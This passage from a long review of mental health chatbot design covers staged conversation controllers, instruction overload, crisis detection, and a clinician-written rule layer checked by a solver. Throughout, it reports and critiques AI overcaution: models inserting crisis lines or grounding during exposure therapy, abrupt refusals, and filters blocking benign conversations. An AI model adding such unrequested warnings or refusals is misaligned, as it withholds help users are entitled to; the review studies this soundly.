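4. the user has put a new insight into words
5. the conversation has reached a natural close

This chatbot changes phases mainly by the number of turns, with a limit of 18 for the session. Only the first milestone can delay a change, by keeping the conversation in the second phase until the evaluating call finds a limiting belief. The chatbot therefore depends less on a model's judgement than the Self-Attachment one does, but it may leave a phase because its turns have run out while the user is still in the middle of something.

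Menzel and colleagues give two reasons for not putting everything in one prompt. Models follow each instruction less well when a prompt contains more of them, especially if the instruction is in the middle of a long text. Models also tend to agree with users, so a model that has to both comfort the user and challenge a belief will mostly comfort the user.

The trial recruited 254 adults in the US and UK through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of these, 121 used the chatbot once and 133 only filled in questionnaires. After seven days, scores on a breakup distress scale that runs from 16 to 64 had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 without it (d = −0.70). After about a month the difference in improvement had shrunk to 2.6 points (d = −0.26), mainly because the control group had continued to recover.

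About a third of participants (32.7%) didn't complete the seven-day questionnaire, with similar rates in both groups. If the people who left were those who disliked the chatbot, the result is too favourable. Only the chatbot group saw their distress score in the app, which may have affected later answers. The breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third of participants were already in a new relationship, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

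It provides even less evidence about the phases, because the control group had no chatbot and any sympathetic conversation might have helped as much. Menzel and colleagues recommend a comparison with a supportive chatbot that lacks the structured sequence. To test their reasoning about prompts, they would also need a version with all four phases in a single prompt.

### How many instructions a model can follow

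Other research supports the claim that long lists of instructions are hard for models to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required or forbidden words. By 80 rules, none of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a reply that followed all of them.

This sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all N rules is p to the power of N:

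| Chance of following each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 2% |

A model that follows 95% of its instructions will therefore almost never follow every instruction in a list of 80. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern: accuracy on individual instructions stays relatively high while the share of replies that follow all of them falls. In a mental health chatbot, missing a rule about self-harm could be disastrous, whereas missing one about tone is a nuisance.

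In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many instructions a model can follow at once. The model had to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others, and each replacement rule counted as one instruction. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. Following an instruction like "challenge the belief without dismissing the pain" is surely harder than swapping one word for another, so the figure doesn't carry over to therapy prompts.

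Conversation length also affects how well models follow instructions. Kutomanov reviews a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow constraints taken from real conversations for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. In another of the reviewed tests, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. This suggests that repeating the important instructions at every turn could be a simpler remedy than a state machine. Overit in effect does this too, since it adds the current phase's instructions to the prompt each time.

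These tests probably exaggerate the problem for therapy, because all their rules apply at the same time. The instructions for closing a session don't compete with those for opening it if the model correctly identifies the current stage. In Kuhlmeier and colleagues' tests with simulated patients, the single prompt got through all its phases. The research on overload gives developers reason to suspect that a long prompt may cause problems, but they still have to test their own.

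### The case for keeping the stages outside the model

Devilee, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity* that a prompt can influence a model's behavior but can't guarantee it. In some treatments, the order of the steps is a safety measure. Their example is Competitive Memory Training, a seven-phase treatment for low self-esteem. In the first phase, the patient describes negative beliefs and the therapist doesn't challenge them. The patient then builds up positive memories over several phases and doesn't face situations that trigger insecurity until the fifth. If a chatbot brought up those situations in the second phase, its message might sound kind, and a filter for harmful text would let it through.

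If a separate program tracks the phase of treatment, it can block later techniques until the patient meets set criteria. It can also log every transition, so a clinician can see when and why the chatbot moved on. A single prompt leaves no such record unless the model writes one. The log is perhaps the strongest argument for a separate program, because it remains useful even when the decision to move on was wrong.

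Devilee and colleagues haven't built the system. They discuss three objections: it is more complex than a plain chatbot, it may feel rigid to young people who are used to free conversation, and following a protocol closely doesn't guarantee that patients get better.

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an external controller. It divides the first session of cognitive behavioural therapy into eleven stages, each with a written goal. After each client reply, small language models score how close the reply is in meaning to the goal and how likely it is to fulfil that goal. For example, "I don't know how I feel" is close to the goal of a mood check but doesn't fulfil it. The program moves on when the combined score reaches 0.8 out of 1, or when the stage reaches its limit of 2 to 10 turns.

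GPT-4o mini played both counsellor and client. When the model had the whole protocol in one prompt, the average score at the end of a stage was 0.48 for anxious clients and 0.38 for depressed clients. When the controller supplied one stage at a time, the averages were 0.78 and 0.77.

The comparison is biased towards the controller because it measures success with the same score the controller uses to decide when to move on, so the controller's stages naturally end with higher scores. ProKnow's safety lexicon had the same flaw. The controller also used about 65 counsellor messages per session, compared with 50 for the single prompt. The result does show that the single prompt often left a stage before the client had said what the stage was meant to bring out, at least by this measure and with a small model from 2024.

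### When the user's need doesn't fit the stage

DeepSAGE limits the number of turns in a stage because some clients never say what the stage requires, and the program would otherwise keep asking. When the limit is reached without the goal being met, the program moves on anyway. This accounted for 39% of the transitions in a tuning run with the chosen settings. A user who needs longer to describe a problem therefore gets a lesson on thoughts and feelings before they have finished.

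Sometimes the user wants something that the designers didn't provide for. In the experiment by Wasenmüller and colleagues, more than 80% of the forbidden moves went from choosing an exercise straight to ending the session. In almost all of these cases, the simulated patient had said that none of the exercises appealed or that they wanted to stop. The script had no route for this, so the model broke the rule, as most therapists would have done. A strict state machine would have kept offering exercises. The Self-Attachment chatbot avoids the problem by closing politely if the user says no at the offer stage. But designers have to foresee each such exit, as was also found with Tessa.

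Zhang and colleagues' full system fails most seriously when a user is in danger. They trained it to choose among seven counselling moves, such as giving support or clarifying, none of which was a crisis response. When they tested it with messages about suicide, assault, psychosis-like experiences and acute panic, it consistently chose to identify the client's "maladaptive cognitions", or unhelpful patterns of thought. It would therefore respond to someone who had just disclosed an assault by looking for faults in their thinking. Zhang and colleagues say the system shouldn't be used with real people in this form.

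The usual remedy is a crisis state that the program can enter from any stage, but this works only if the crisis is detected. CLARITY has an emergency state with a fixed message telling patients to call an ambulance. In a test on 682 medical chats labelled by physicians, its detector caught 49% of the emergencies, so the message would not have appeared in the rest. Shaposhnikov and colleagues had set the threshold to keep false alarms low, at 2% of the safe chats. As a further safeguard, they give all users a questionnaire about warning signs.

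Tapaway, a web app from the University of Bolton, guides people through Emotional Freedom Techniques, in which they tap on points of the body while thinking about something distressing. A controller with ten states and a separate crisis state runs the session. *Designing a safe generative AI-powered chat assistance system for mental health* (Okike, Eche and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tapaway detected all ten crisis cases in the evaluation, a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% confidence interval of 69.2% to 100%. The interval is wide because there were only ten cases, so the true sensitivity could be well below 100%.

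The lower limit is the sensitivity at which a detector would catch ten crises in a row only 2.5% of the time (0.692^10 ≈ 0.025). A detector that misses one crisis in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time, and one that misses one in ten would do so about 35% of the time. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take 72 crisis cases without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take 368. Okike and colleagues call the finding preliminary and ask for larger studies. Those studies will also need plenty of ambiguous messages, like "I'm tired of all of it", because a detector that catches 368 explicit statements of intent may still miss the ambiguous ones.

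## Prolonged exposure therapy: general safety behaviour against the treatment protocol

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which patients return to the memory they most want to avoid. According to *Treating PTSD*, the American Psychological Association and the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense strongly recommend it. The therapist must let distress rise and continue for a while, whereas chatbots usually try to reduce it. A kindly worded reply can therefore violate the protocol, as it can in Competitive Memory Training.

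### What the protocol asks of a therapist

A course lasts 8 to 15 sessions. The therapist first explains the treatment and helps the patient list safe situations that they avoid because of the trauma, which the patient then practises facing in daily life. From about the third session, they also work on the memory itself, in what therapists call imaginal exposure:

1. The therapist explains the purpose and agrees with the patient where the memory starts and ends.
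2. The patient closes their eyes and tells the memory aloud in the present tense, as if it were happening now. On reaching the end, they start again, for 30 to 45 minutes in all.
3. About every five minutes, the therapist asks for a distress rating. Psychotherapy Academy's *Implementing Imaginal Exposure*, part of a course for therapists, advises interrupting a patient who is doing fine only for this rating, and saving encouragement for the same moment.
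4. Afterwards they discuss what the patient felt, thought and learned.

Prolonged exposure therapy is based on the theory that fear changes when the memory is active and the patient encounters information that contradicts the fear. *Veterans' experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies* gives the example "I can talk about the trauma without falling apart". Calming the patient halfway through interferes with this process. Edna Foa, who created the treatment, told Chrestman in *Staff Perspective* that patients who use breathing exercises during exposure may credit their success to the breathing instead of their own strength. The revised manual keeps the exercises for everyday stress, with instructions for patients not to use them during exposure.

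A chatbot that responds to the first sign of distress by suggesting slow breathing or directing attention to the room cuts short the patient's contact with the memory. If it gives a crisis number, it may suggest that remembering is itself an emergency. Praise can also interrupt exposure. In *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?*, BN, Mattioli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a therapist who says "That's a really powerful insight" during exposure, which sounds empathic but pulls the patient out of the memory.

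### The April 2026 study

BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested how language models respond at such moments. They took 250 points from artificial exposure sessions and had four models write the therapist's next reply: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B.

Three other models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored each reply on six qualities, including whether it acknowledged the distress, was therapeutically appropriate overall, and was faithful to the current phase of the protocol. The models also received the scenario and a reference reply from a system trained on the protocol. No clinician scored any replies.

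GPT-5.4 had also sorted the scenarios by severity. The table gives the average scores for appropriateness and then fidelity, where 1 is best.

| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Crisis-adjacent (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
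| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.06 |

Acknowledgment scores stayed near 1 for most models at every level, so a test of warmth alone would have missed the problem. In one scenario, a client reliving a car crash is frozen in front of oncoming traffic and shaking. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating. Qwen told the client that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Gemini did much the same and added emergency services and a crisis line.

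The judges marked replies as inappropriate 866 times, excluding empty ones. The most common reason was grounding, which means directing the client's attention to the present, such as to their feet on the floor. Judges also objected 274 times to crisis resources offered in the middle of an exercise, but only two of those objections concerned Sonnet. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as a live emergency. For example, it told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

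BN and colleagues call the fall at the highest severity a "crisis cliff", but the scores at that level come from only six scenarios. Three judges rated each scenario, so each score is based on 18 judgments, and Sonnet's fidelity of 0.11 means that two of the 18 were favourable. Another table in the paper gives different figures for the same six scenarios, with Sonnet's appropriateness at 0.33 instead of 0.72. The decline from "distress" to "crisis-adjacent" is smaller but much better supported.

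The severity labels are doubtful too. "Imminent risk" was supposed to mean acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, yet the hostage memory has that label. GPT-5.4 may have treated a frightening memory as present danger, the same mistake Gemini made. If some of the six clients were suicidal, low fidelity would be the right result, because a therapist should then stop the exposure and deal with the risk.

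The judges often disagreed about appropriateness (kappa 0.27) but agreed more on fidelity (0.61). On appropriateness, Opus gave an average of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, so with GPT-5.4 as the only judge there would have been little to report. BN and colleagues read through the disagreements and concluded that Opus had recognised the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 had graded it as an ordinary supportive chat. This explanation is plausible, but clinicians need to confirm it.

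Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the test sessions for a dataset that BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousand Voices of Trauma*. Seven therapists read two of the transcripts; three rated the sessions "not appropriate" and four "somewhat appropriate". Their suggestions included cutting repetitive interventions such as "take a deep breath". The sessions used as context for the test therefore contain some of the behaviour it penalises.

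### Is safety training the cause?

BN and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use it partly to make models cautious about self-harm. The explanation is plausible, since a cautious model would offer a distressed stranger grounding and helplines. But the study's design can't establish it, because all four models are safety-trained and differ in size, maker and much else. Isolating the cause would require training two copies of one model, one with the safety data and one without, and giving both the same prompt.

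Other explanations fit the results at least as well. The models may not have known what the exercise required. BN and colleagues report no system prompt for the exposure test, and fidelity was poor even in routine scenarios, which contained little to trigger safety behaviour. Telling a client who is recalling a siege to obey the police looks more like misunderstanding the exercise than excessive caution. Sonnet, which is also safety-trained, almost never inserted crisis resources.

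BN and colleagues call the phrase "you are safe" a protocol violation. It appeared in 34% of Sonnet's replies and 1.6% of GPT-OSS's, yet Sonnet had the highest appropriateness scores and GPT-OSS the lowest. The judges agreed no better than chance on whether replies avoided false reassurance.

In a second experiment, the models performed cognitive restructuring on 146 short cases that therapists had prepared. In this technique, a therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. This time a system prompt instructed the models to stay in the therapist's role and not to add crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. All four did well, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.96.

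BN and colleagues then added language such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 harmless cases about things like housework and sleep. Qwen and Gemini carried on as before. GPT-OSS completed only 71% of these exercises, compared with 92% of the originals. Sonnet nearly always did the exercise but often added a question about safety, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

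The models rank differently here than in the exposure test, although BN and colleagues say this replicates the exposure result, with the models in the same order. Qwen and Gemini, which had zero fidelity in the hardest exposure scenarios, were the most robust here, while Sonnet went from best to second worst. The system prompt may explain part of the reversal. If so, some of the problems in the exposure test came from missing instructions, which are much easier to fix than training.

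The scoring also penalizes Sonnet for something a clinician would normally do. Someone who mentions thoughts of self-harm during an exercise about housework needs a follow-up question, which is the first step in an escalation pathway. The judges recorded no safety content from Qwen or Gemini in these cases. BN and colleagues describe this as robust, but it could equally be under-escalation.

GPT-OSS stopped mid-sentence in some cases. BN and colleagues attribute this to avoidance of distressing material, but a small model that reached a length limit would also stop mid-sentence, and GPT-OSS had already left 8% of the ordinary exercises incomplete.

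The title's other claim, that the training can be harmful, also goes beyond the data. Each exposure test covered a single reply to an imaginary client, so the study could not measure whether symptoms improved or got worse. It does show that several models from early 2026, some since superseded, often gave replies that conflict with exposure therapy when they had no instructions on how to conduct it.

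### Comparison with human therapists

The study included no human therapists, and ordinary ones might not have scored very well. They are evidently prone to the same overcaution, even without the safety training given to AI models. *Changes in Comorbid Conditions After Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* cites a finding that 51% of clinicians consider any form of dissociation a reason not to use exposure. Dissociation is a disruption of normal awareness in which a patient may feel detached or lose track of where they are. According to *Ten misconceptions about trauma-focused CBT for PTSD*, fear of it often leads therapists to avoid trauma memories or to put a long stabilisation phase first, although research doesn't support either precaution.

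The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether models are more cautious than therapists, researchers could give the same scenarios to models, general therapists and exposure specialists, and have other specialists rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. But even a specialist is a poor standard for a chatbot that someone uses alone, because the specialist has assessed the patient and obtained consent, can see and hear them, and will meet them again next week. A more relevant comparison would be whatever the person would otherwise have done, such as waiting for treatment or using a self-help programme.

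### Abrupt refusals and repeated crisis messages

Many chatbots go further than soothing and end the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose that this can itself cause harm, which they call abrupt refusal secondary harm. In their account, a person confides in a chatbot and comes to feel understood. Then a safety rule replaces the warm replies with a fixed message such as "I can't continue this conversation". The person feels rejected, and perhaps ashamed, when they most need help, and becomes less willing to seek it from software or people.

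Ni and Yang borrow the mechanism from research on human relationships. Therapists regard ending treatment suddenly as abandonment, and a break in trust can lead a patient to leave treatment unless the therapist repairs it. A chatbot has no professional relationship with its users, but they can still become attached to it.

The direct evidence is very limited. Ni and Yang reproduce one anonymous social media post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot before an automated warning interrupted the conversation. They also quote participants in an earlier study of chatbot use for mental health, who called the safety messages "arbitrary" and "unsettling" and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These accounts show that some people dislike refusals, but not how many, or whether anyone's condition worsened as a result. People who trigger a safety rule are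 often already distressed, so later distress may have other causes. Ni and Yang present the idea as a hypothesis and make no definitive causal claims.

Repeated crisis messages are a slightly different problem, because the conversation continues. HopeBot's users found its repeated advice to see a professional scripted, which is more irritating than harmful, but a trauma survivor might be hurt more. If every attempt to describe an assault brings up a hotline number, the person could conclude that the memory is too dangerous to talk about, which is the belief that exposure is meant to correct. This prediction follows from the theory of the treatment, but neither BN and colleagues nor Ni and Yang tested it on users.

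As a remedy, Ni and Yang suggest a staged refusal. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. When a rule is triggered, it acknowledges the feeling, states the rule in plain words and offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It then explains that the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault, and checks that the plan suits the user. Sword Health's safety layer was later designed to escalate without losing rapport.

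The staged version is also untested, and it could harm a suicidal person by keeping them talking to software when they need a human. Ni and Yang acknowledge this risk and call for randomised trials. Those trials would need to measure how soon people reach help, because a gentler refusal may delay help even if people prefer it.

### The case against attempting exposure

An unsupervised chatbot may be right to decline exposure altogether. *Computer-Assisted In Sensu Exposure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes exposure exercises as emotionally demanding without a therapist's support. It reports high levels of dissociation in 15% to 33% of people with PTSD and cites evidence that dissociating during exposure impedes learning. A therapist may notice a blank stare or a change in the voice, but a text chatbot receives only a pause, which could also mean that the user has stepped away.

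Standard prolonged exposure doesn't suit typing, because the patient speaks aloud with closed eyes. Foa has asked whether writing would work as well, and the Veterans Affairs and Defense guideline strongly recommends written narrative exposure as a standalone treatment. It would be better to base a text chatbot on a protocol designed for writing.

Some evidence supports letting a chatbot help with exposure. Patients already do some exposure alone, by listening to recordings of their sessions at home. Foa says that very few patients, if any, get worse, and *Ten misconceptions about trauma-focused CBT for PTSD* cites two studies in which dissociation before treatment didn't change how well the treatment worked. But all of this evidence comes from treatment that a therapist planned and monitored, so it supports letting a chatbot help with homework between sessions much more than letting it start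 exposure with a stranger.

Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a car crash hasn't consented to relive it for 40 minutes, and may only want comfort. Grounding is a reasonable default for that person, but a mistake in an app that claims to deliver prolonged exposure.

### Telling expected distress from danger

A risk classifier that reads one message at a time is a poor safeguard for an app that delivers exposure under a clinician's supervision. The protocol has patients describe past violence in the present tense, which removes the clearest sign that the danger is over. "He has a gun and I can't get out" could be a memory or an emergency. A threshold on the distress rating wouldn't help, because high ratings are part of the treatment. Psychotherapy Academy's *Handling Emotional Over-Engagement in PE Therapy for PTSD* distinguishes high distress from true over-engagement, a very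 rare state in which the patient is too overwhelmed to learn anything.

A state machine could give the classifier the missing context. It would enter an exposure stage only after a clinician had approved the exercise and the patient had answered fixed questions about current suicidal thoughts. It would also store the patient and therapist's agreed outline of the memory. The classifier could then compare each message with the stage and the outline. The messages below are invented and assume a patient whose outline describes an armed robbery.

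| Message during exposure | Likely meaning | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| "He has a gun. I'm shaking." | Part of the memory | Lets the patient continue and asks for a rating when it is due |
| "95 out of 100" | Expected distress | Gives brief encouragement and continues |
| "Where am I? He's here in the room" | Possible loss of contact with the present | Asks the patient to open their eyes and use the past tense, and alerts the clinician |
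| "I've got the pills next to me" | Possible danger now, and not in the outline | Stops the exposure and starts the escalation pathway |
| "I can't do this any more" | Unclear | Asks whether the patient means the exercise or being alive |

The third row calls for the same grounding that was wrong in the car crash scenario. Over-engaged patients need it, so the software has to control when the chatbot uses phrases such as "you are in this room" rather than ban them.

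The rule in the last row is fail-closed. When the software is uncertain, it asks a short question, which interrupts the exercise about as much as asking for a distress rating does. It starts the full crisis response only if the answer calls for it. If the patient doesn't answer, the software should alert a person, because silence could mean dissociation.

The software would still depend on a model to interpret the messages, and including the treatment stage in the model's input could make its errors more likely. At a stage where patients often talk about death, the model may mistake a statement of current suicidal intent for part of the memory, especially when the trauma was itself a suicide attempt. Signs of current intent therefore need to override the stage, and the software needs to repeat the fixed questions after each exercise. Developers would have to test this with pairs of messages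 that use the same words, once to describe a memory and once to express present danger, and count both missed emergencies and false alarms.

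## A rule base written by clinicians and checked by a solver

When a chatbot's safety depends on a trained risk classifier, clinicians can't read the criteria for a crisis response because they are spread across the model's parameters. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tried to write the criteria down in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules for a chatbot's replies. A language model answers questions about each exchange, and ordinary code applies the rules to its answers. By contrast, a model makes most of the decisions in the filter that Reddy and Reddy proposed after the Tessa incident.

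Lyu and colleagues published the work in October 2026. They tested the system only on stored conversations, and each test covered one message and one reply.

### The four rules

The research team drafted the rules from published guidelines. The clinicians then corrected and completed them while labelling 94 user messages. The final rules are:

1. If the exchange counts as a crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain a recognised crisis resource.
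2. If severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest contacting a licensed medical or mental health professional.
3. The reply must never give a dose of a medication it names, or instructions for taking it.
4. If the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

The definitions behind these rules are very literal. Only the numbers 988 and 911 count as recognised crisis resources, so a reply breaks rule 1 if it names a hotline without its number or gives the correct helpline for a user in Britain. Lyu and colleagues tested replies from five models, two of which never wrote either number. The system blocked 84.5% and 75.4% of those two models' replies, compared with 34% to 47% for the other three, although the mix of messages also differed between models.

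Rule 4 counts any number as a target, even in a warning such as "1,200 calories is too low". Rule 3, by contrast, applies only if the reply names the medication, so "take two more of them tonight" would pass.

Severity has its own formula. The clinicians recognised four crisis signals: signs of planned or intended harm to oneself or others, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities. Distress and impairment in daily life are each graded none, mild, moderate or high. Then:

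severity = crisis, if any crisis signal is present

severity = the higher of the two grades, otherwise

Two high grades therefore never add up to a crisis. The definition of an acute spike is also narrow. "I can't take it anymore" counts if it refers to the person's life, but not if it refers to a breakup.

### One message through the layer

Suppose a user writes, "Since I moved to night shifts I only sleep four hours. Any tips?" The chatbot drafts, "Try blackout curtains, and keep the same bedtime on your days off." The table lists the sixteen facts the system collects, with invented answers for this exchange. The last column gives the value the code fills in when the model can't determine a fact.

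| Fact | In this exchange | If undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| **User's message** | | |
| Signs of planned or intended harm | no | yes |
| Acute spike in distress | no | yes |
| Mention of lethal means | no | yes |
| Question about medication quantities | no | yes |
| Distress | undetermined | high |
| Impairment | none | high |
| Subject of the conversation | neither self-harm nor eating | self-harm |
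| **Chatbot's reply** | | |
| Contains any crisis resource | no | no |
| Contains 988 or 911 | no | no |
| Suggests a professional | no | no |
| Names a medication | no | yes |
| Gives a dose | no | yes |
| Gives instructions for taking medication | no | yes |
| Gives a numeric target | no | yes |
| Affirms the behaviour | no | yes |
| Validates the user's emotion | no | no |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in late 2024, supplies fifteen of the facts in one call. Code supplies the remaining fact by searching the reply for 988 or 911. No rule uses the last fact in the table; the system records it only for reviewers.

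The user hasn't said how they feel, so the model leaves the distress grade undetermined. Because the system is fail-closed, the code changes the grade to "high". There is no crisis signal, so severity is the higher of "high" and "none", which is "high". Rule 1 doesn't apply, because this is neither a crisis nor a conversation about self-harm. Rule 2 applies from "moderate" upwards, and the draft breaks it by not suggesting a professional. The code keeps the advice about curtains and adds a line recommending professional help.

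Along with this verdict, the code records which rules the reply broke and which facts the code filled in by default. A developer can then see that a question about sleep led to a referral because the distress grade was missing.

A different missing fact would have had a much larger effect. If a user writes "I'm tired of all of it" and the model can't tell whether this is an acute spike in distress, the code assumes that it is. The exchange then counts as a crisis, and the code replaces any reply that lacks 988 or 911 with a fallback message. It also replaces any reply that breaks rule 3 or 4. The fallback messages and the referral line are still placeholders that the clinicians haven't approved.

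### What the solver proved

Lyu and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, an SMT solver. They had it search for a combination of facts that would violate a given property under the rules. If Z3 proves that there is none, the property always holds. They proved seven properties this way. One is that severity is never lower than either grade. Another is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers rule 1 unless it also counts as a crisis, an exception one of the clinicians asked for.

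A separate program went through every valid combination of the sixteen facts, 393,216 in all. The total comes from four yes-or-no crisis signals, two grades with four levels each, four possible subjects (a number implied by the total), three possible states for crisis resources (none, unrecognised or recognised) and seven other yes-or-no facts:

2⁴ × 4² × 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 393,216

In every case the code reached exactly one verdict, and it passed a reply only if the reply broke no rule.

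These results are modest because several of the seven properties nearly restate the definitions, and an ordinary program can check a rule base this small without a solver. The proofs are mainly useful later, when a clinician changes a rule and the team can rerun them in seconds to see whether the change has undone an earlier decision. Z3 doesn't run while the chatbot is in use.

Lyu and colleagues' proofs also guarantee the right verdict only if the facts are right, and a language model supplies nearly all of those facts. Suppose a user writes "I've counted them all out on the table", meaning pills, and the model finds no crisis signal, no distress and no impairment. A cheerful reply would pass, and the record would show a valid derivation from false facts. Even the one fact that code supplies can mislead, since a reply that advised against calling 988 would satisfy rule 1.

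The clinicians' labels allow a rough check of the model's answers. The clinicians marked crisis resources as relevant to 18 of the 94 messages. The model found a crisis signal in 15 of those 18, but also in 30 of the other 76. Some of the 30 may not be errors, because the labels record whether a rule was relevant, not whether each fact was true. No clinician has checked the facts that the model extracts from replies. The fail-closed rule applies only when the model leaves a fact undetermined, so a wrong but definite answer goes straight to the rules.

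### How often the clinicians agreed

The labels are only as reliable as the clinicians' judgement. Both clinicians labelled all 94 messages independently:

| Judgement | Same answer, of 94 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources relevant | 80 (85%) | 0.59 |
| Referral relevant | 76 (81%) | 0.50 |
| Medication rule relevant | 93 (99%) | 0.88 |
| Non-reinforcement rule relevant | 85 (90%) | 0.72 |
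| Exact severity, on five levels | 59 (63%) | 0.51 |

Their severity ratings differed by at most one level on 89 of the 94 messages. But a one-level difference can change the verdict, since rule 2 applies to moderate severity and not to mild. The high agreement on medication is less informative than it looks, because only five messages involved it.

The clinicians disagreed on at least one judgement for 52 messages, and for these they had agreed in advance to use the more experienced clinician's label. That clinician's written answers also settled the last four questions about the rules. The rule base therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one person, a trainee. Lyu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other clinician's labels and reached the same general conclusions, but they don't present the rules as a broad clinical consensus.

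Writing rules forced the clinicians to resolve a disagreement that a classifier trained on their labels would have hidden. In a pilot with 19 messages, they disagreed most about crisis resources, partly because they hadn't decided whether self-injury without suicidal intent should count. One clinician decided that it should and that disordered eating should not. That decision is written into rule 1, where another clinician can read it and object.

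### Comparison with an LLM judge

Most developers would give a model the rules and ask it whether a reply breaks them. Lyu and colleagues compared this approach with theirs on 294 conversations, which included benign messages, direct expressions of crisis and indirect requests for dangerous information. As the judge, they used the same Llama model that extracted the facts, and they gave it the full text of the rules.

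The two methods reached the same final outcome in 104 conversations (35.4%). They agreed on rule 3 in 95.2% of cases but on rule 1 in only 48.6%. The judge gave identical answers in three repeated runs, so randomness doesn't explain the disagreement.

| Result | Rule layer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 marked as lacking a crisis resource, of 65 | 0 | 55 |
| False alarms about crisis resources, of 81 | 39 (48.1%) | 23 (28.4%) |
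| Missing crisis resources overlooked, of 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Benign conversations blocked, of 50 | 22 | 4 |
| Time per conversation | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

In the first row, the judge marked 55 replies as lacking a crisis resource although the number was in the text. When Lyu and colleagues asked the same model only whether each of those replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. It could find the number but didn't apply the rule correctly. When the judge was allowed to explain its reasoning, it still made the error on 54 replies.

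The rule layer can't make this error, because code searches for the number. A developer could run the same search before using an LLM judge and overrule the judge when the search finds a match. Lyu and colleagues simulated this using the judge's answers on each rule. Overall agreement rose to at most 41.5%, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

Some of it came from rule 4. The judge reported 106 violations, but 19 of the 20 that the team examined contained neither a numeric target nor any approval of the behaviour. When the judge could explain its reasoning before answering, it reported only 35. It did worse when it had to answer at once, as did the models that had to fill in a strict format before working through a problem. Lyu and colleagues tested one judge, from 2024, with one main prompt, so the result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general.

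Agreement between the methods also doesn't show which was right. Where the clinicians' labels provide a reference, the judge did better because it raised fewer false alarms. Each method overlooked two of the 13 missing crisis resources, but that sample is too small to show that they are equally safe. Two misses in 13 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 42%.

The rule layer's advantage is that a developer can trace its errors. When Lyu and colleagues reran both methods with some randomness, the layer's outcomes changed in 37 conversations and the judge's in 30. They could trace each of the layer's changes to particular facts, but could trace none of the judge's. Being able to trace errors could help a team that maintains a chatbot for years, though no study has tested whether the layer's records help an independent reviewer find and correct them.

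Blocking 22 of 50 benign conversations is a serious fault, and the fail-closed treatment of undetermined facts explains little of it. When Lyu and colleagues treated those facts as harmless instead, only two of the 294 outcomes changed. Most of the 22 blocks must therefore come from the model's definite answers or from the rules.

The subject of the conversation is one likely cause. The self-harm part of rule 1 changed five of the 294 outcomes when it used facts from an earlier version of the questions, and 42 when it used facts from the final version. The rule was the same both times, but the model classified many more conversations as about self-harm with the final version.

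### The cost of being fail-closed

Fail-closed treatment had a much larger effect on a second set of conversations. Lyu and colleagues took 500 health prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. The prompts resemble harmful requests, but most of the safety models on a panel had classified each one as harmless. Llama 3.3 wrote the replies, and the team ran them through the layer before and after the rules and questions were revised.

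The revision was meant to reflect the clinicians' decisions more accurately. It added self-injury to rule 1, narrowed the definition of an acute spike in distress, and counted impairment only if it was linked to the person's symptoms or state of mind. On the labelled messages, false crisis signals fell from 55 to 30 of 76, while missed crisis signals rose from one to three of 18. But on the 500 new prompts, the share of replies blocked rose from 6% to 16%.

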